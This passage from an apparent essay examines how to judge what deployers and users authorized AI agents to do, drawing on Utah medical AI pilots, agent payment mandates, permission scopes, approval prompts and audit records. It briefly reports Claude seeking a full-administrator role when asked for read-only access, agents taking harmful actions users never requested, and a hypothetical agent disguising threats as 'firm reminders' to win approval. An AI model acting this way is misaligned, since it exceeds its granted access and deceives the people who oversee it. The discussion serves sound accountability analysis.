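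Reviewing every early case also gives a deployer the error rate that the lender never had. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes an earlier Utah pilot in which an AI from Doctronic recommends whether to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own, but that result would fall short of Nolla's 95% target for moving on.

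The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla's pilot to 12 months and to the services in its written proposal, and requires all parties to sign any change to that proposal. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to include patients as young as 13 one day. The service is now for adults, so Nolla would presumably need a signed change first.

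Under the agreement, Utah's permission is also not "an endorsement or approval" of Nolla's use of AI. So the state is like the shop manager who allows refunds without wanting anyone to ask for one. Nolla, however, does intend suitable patients to receive prescriptions, because it built its service to issue them.

### Payment mandates

Like AP2, the payment standard Verifiable Intent separates a general instruction from approval of a specific purchase. Mastercard plans to build it into its service for payments by agents. Ecosyste.ms reproduces two examples from the standard's documentation. A user who says "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99" confirms the final purchase, so the record shows an intention to buy those balls. A user who says "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse" sets limits and lets the agent choose, so the record shows an intention to buy a racket,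 but no particular one.

AP2 used to call its record of the user's conditions an "Intent Mandate" and its record of a finished purchase a "Cart Mandate". The current names, "open" and "closed", are better because a person who signs for a finished cart also has an intention, and a more specific one.

Mandates can leave out what the user cared about most. Under AP2, anyone who adds a new kind of constraint must supply a way for software to check it, and "kind to my bad elbow" is harder to check than "under $300." If the agent buys a racket that hurts the user's arm, an assessor should look at the conversation that came before the mandate as well as the signed limits.

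Several of AP2's rules would suit the lender:

- The agent should get the shortest expiry date that allows it to finish the task.
- It may not present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, which stops it from using one permission for several purchases.
- The screen on which the user gives consent must run on ordinary code, with no language model involved.

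The last rule prevents an agent from wording its own requests for permission. If the lender's agent wrote these requests, it could describe a threat as a "firm reminder", and the collector might approve the threat without ever seeing it.

Card companies do not yet routinely share this information. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card standards, is developing a way for merchants, card issuers and networks to find out what a consumer authorized an agent to do. EMVCo has published a draft for comment.

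### Permission scopes

Permission scopes in agent software specify which tools, files or services an agent can use, but record much less about anyone's aims. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking them first. About 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed anything that starts a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Most of these users probably just wanted to run their own programs without interruption, so an assessor cannot infer that they wanted everything their rule permits.

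*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found in a user study that participants commonly granted an agent too much permission or too little. Agents can also seek too much access. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the auto mode classifier caught the mismatch.

A narrow scope is better evidence of what the authorizer wanted than a wide one. If the lender gave its agent no way to contact employers, it is hard to argue that the lender wanted employers to learn about customers' debts. If the agent could contact anyone, the lender may have wanted this or may have accepted the default setting. The wide scope is still relevant to whether the lender was careless, since the lender could have prevented some harms by withholding access.

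### What a click can show

By August 2026, Claude Code's users were approving 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic figure, cited by the software engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), was 93%. The two figures may cover different users, so the difference doesn't prove that people have become less careful. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness either, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Most testers approved the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted, which is much stronger evidence of carelessness.

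Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The approval method may not explain the whole difference, because flagged sessions are not typical and users had chosen their own mode. Still, requiring approval did not ensure that the agent did only what its user wanted.

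A click shows only that a person intended what she understood herself to be approving. If the screen displays the full text of message A, and the collector reads it, knows that the threat is false and clicks "send", she intends to send a false threat. If the screen displays only "Payment reminder 18,233: send?", she intends to send a reminder. If she can see the text but clicks without reading it, she intends to clear her queue, and she may be careless or reckless about what she is sending.

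When a deployer knows that a person cannot judge an act but asks them to click "approve" anyway, the click mainly shifts blame to that person. According to *The Permission Prompt Is a UX Bug* (tianpan.co, 2026), investigators tend to write "the user approved the action" after an incident and stop there, when they should start their analysis from that fact. Valente uses the term "agency laundering" for systems that make refusal so awkward that the user formally authorizes an act while the agent effectively decides on it.

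Valente suggests looking for inattention in the pattern of approvals, since each one looks normal in the log. If a message takes half a minute to read and the collector approves one every two seconds, she is not reading them. If she refuses messages to shared addresses at the same rate as ordinary reminders, she is probably not telling them apart. An assessor who finds such a pattern should ask who set the collector's pace and whether that person had seen the same figures.

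Claude Code's users rejected the agent's plans far more often than its single permission requests. Plans may need changing more often, but they may also be easier to judge than a long series of technical commands. The lender could therefore show the collector one plan for all 300 shared addresses, such as asking each customer to log in to a private page, instead of 300 separate letters. She would probably think harder about the plan. But she would be giving class authorization again and could miss the one letter that goes wrong, so the most dangerous acts still need separate approval. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

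### Records for an assessor

Chiappetta and Mahari recommend detailed audit logs, but an assessor needs information about the people involved as well as a log of what the agent did.

| Record | What an assessor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every version of the authorization, with its author and date | What the deployer approved when the agent acted |
| The targets and bonuses that applied at the time | Whether the deployer was asking for more than it wrote down |
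| Tests, complaints and estimates of harm, with the dates on which people read them | What each person knew, and when |
| Precautions that the deployer turned down, with its reasons | Whether the risk was justified, and whether the deployer was relying on the harm |
| The data that the agent had when it acted | Whether it misread good records or relied on bad ones |
| What each approver saw, how long they took and what they refused | Whether an approval shows any intention |

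The date someone read a complaint is easy to overlook. In the lender's case, the customer's email arrived on 12 June and the head of collections read it on 22 June. An archive that recorded only the arrival date would make her seem reckless from 12 June, ten days before she read the complaint.

The lender should keep these records as events happen, because an agent's later explanation of its own conduct is a poor substitute. Somebody outside the collections department should control the archive, so that the people under investigation can't edit it. The archive also puts customers at risk because it contains thousands of letters about their debts, so the lender should restrict access and delete the letters once the period for bringing claims has passed.

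### Documents that serve to shift blame

A lender could follow all this advice in bad faith. It could ban threats in writing, set a collection target that the agent cannot reach without making threats, and point to the ban when a customer complains. It could also name a senior collector as approver mainly to have someone to fire.

The best way to check an authorization is to compare it with what the lender spent and did. The third clause requires about 133 hours of a collector's time each month for shared addresses alone. If the lender pays for 20 hours, it never expected the clause to work. If the agent reached its limit of 2,000 messages and the manager raised the limit the same afternoon without reading anything, the limit was not serious. A detailed authorization makes these comparisons easier because it contains promises an assessor can test, while the manager's original sentence contained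 hardly any.

A document should assign duties without excusing anyone from them. Utah's agreement makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating its service. Nolla's terms of service cannot exclude its legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by what the AI produces, and the company had to submit those terms to the state before launch. Someone in the lender's position should draft the same way. The document can require the collector to read each message properly and the lender to give her time to do it, but it should not require the collector or the customers to sign away the lender's responsibility.

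Honest documents can also be used against the people who write them. If a lender records "we expect four disclosures a month", a customer's lawyer can use that as evidence, while a rival that never made an estimate has no such record. If assessors treat every estimate as an admission of fault, deployers will learn not to make any. Assessors should therefore look at what the lender did with its estimate. A careful company estimates the harm, reduces it and explains why the remainder was worth accepting. Estimating the harm and carrying on regardless is worse than an ordinary oversight. The rival should be held responsible for the harm it would have predicted if it had made an estimate.
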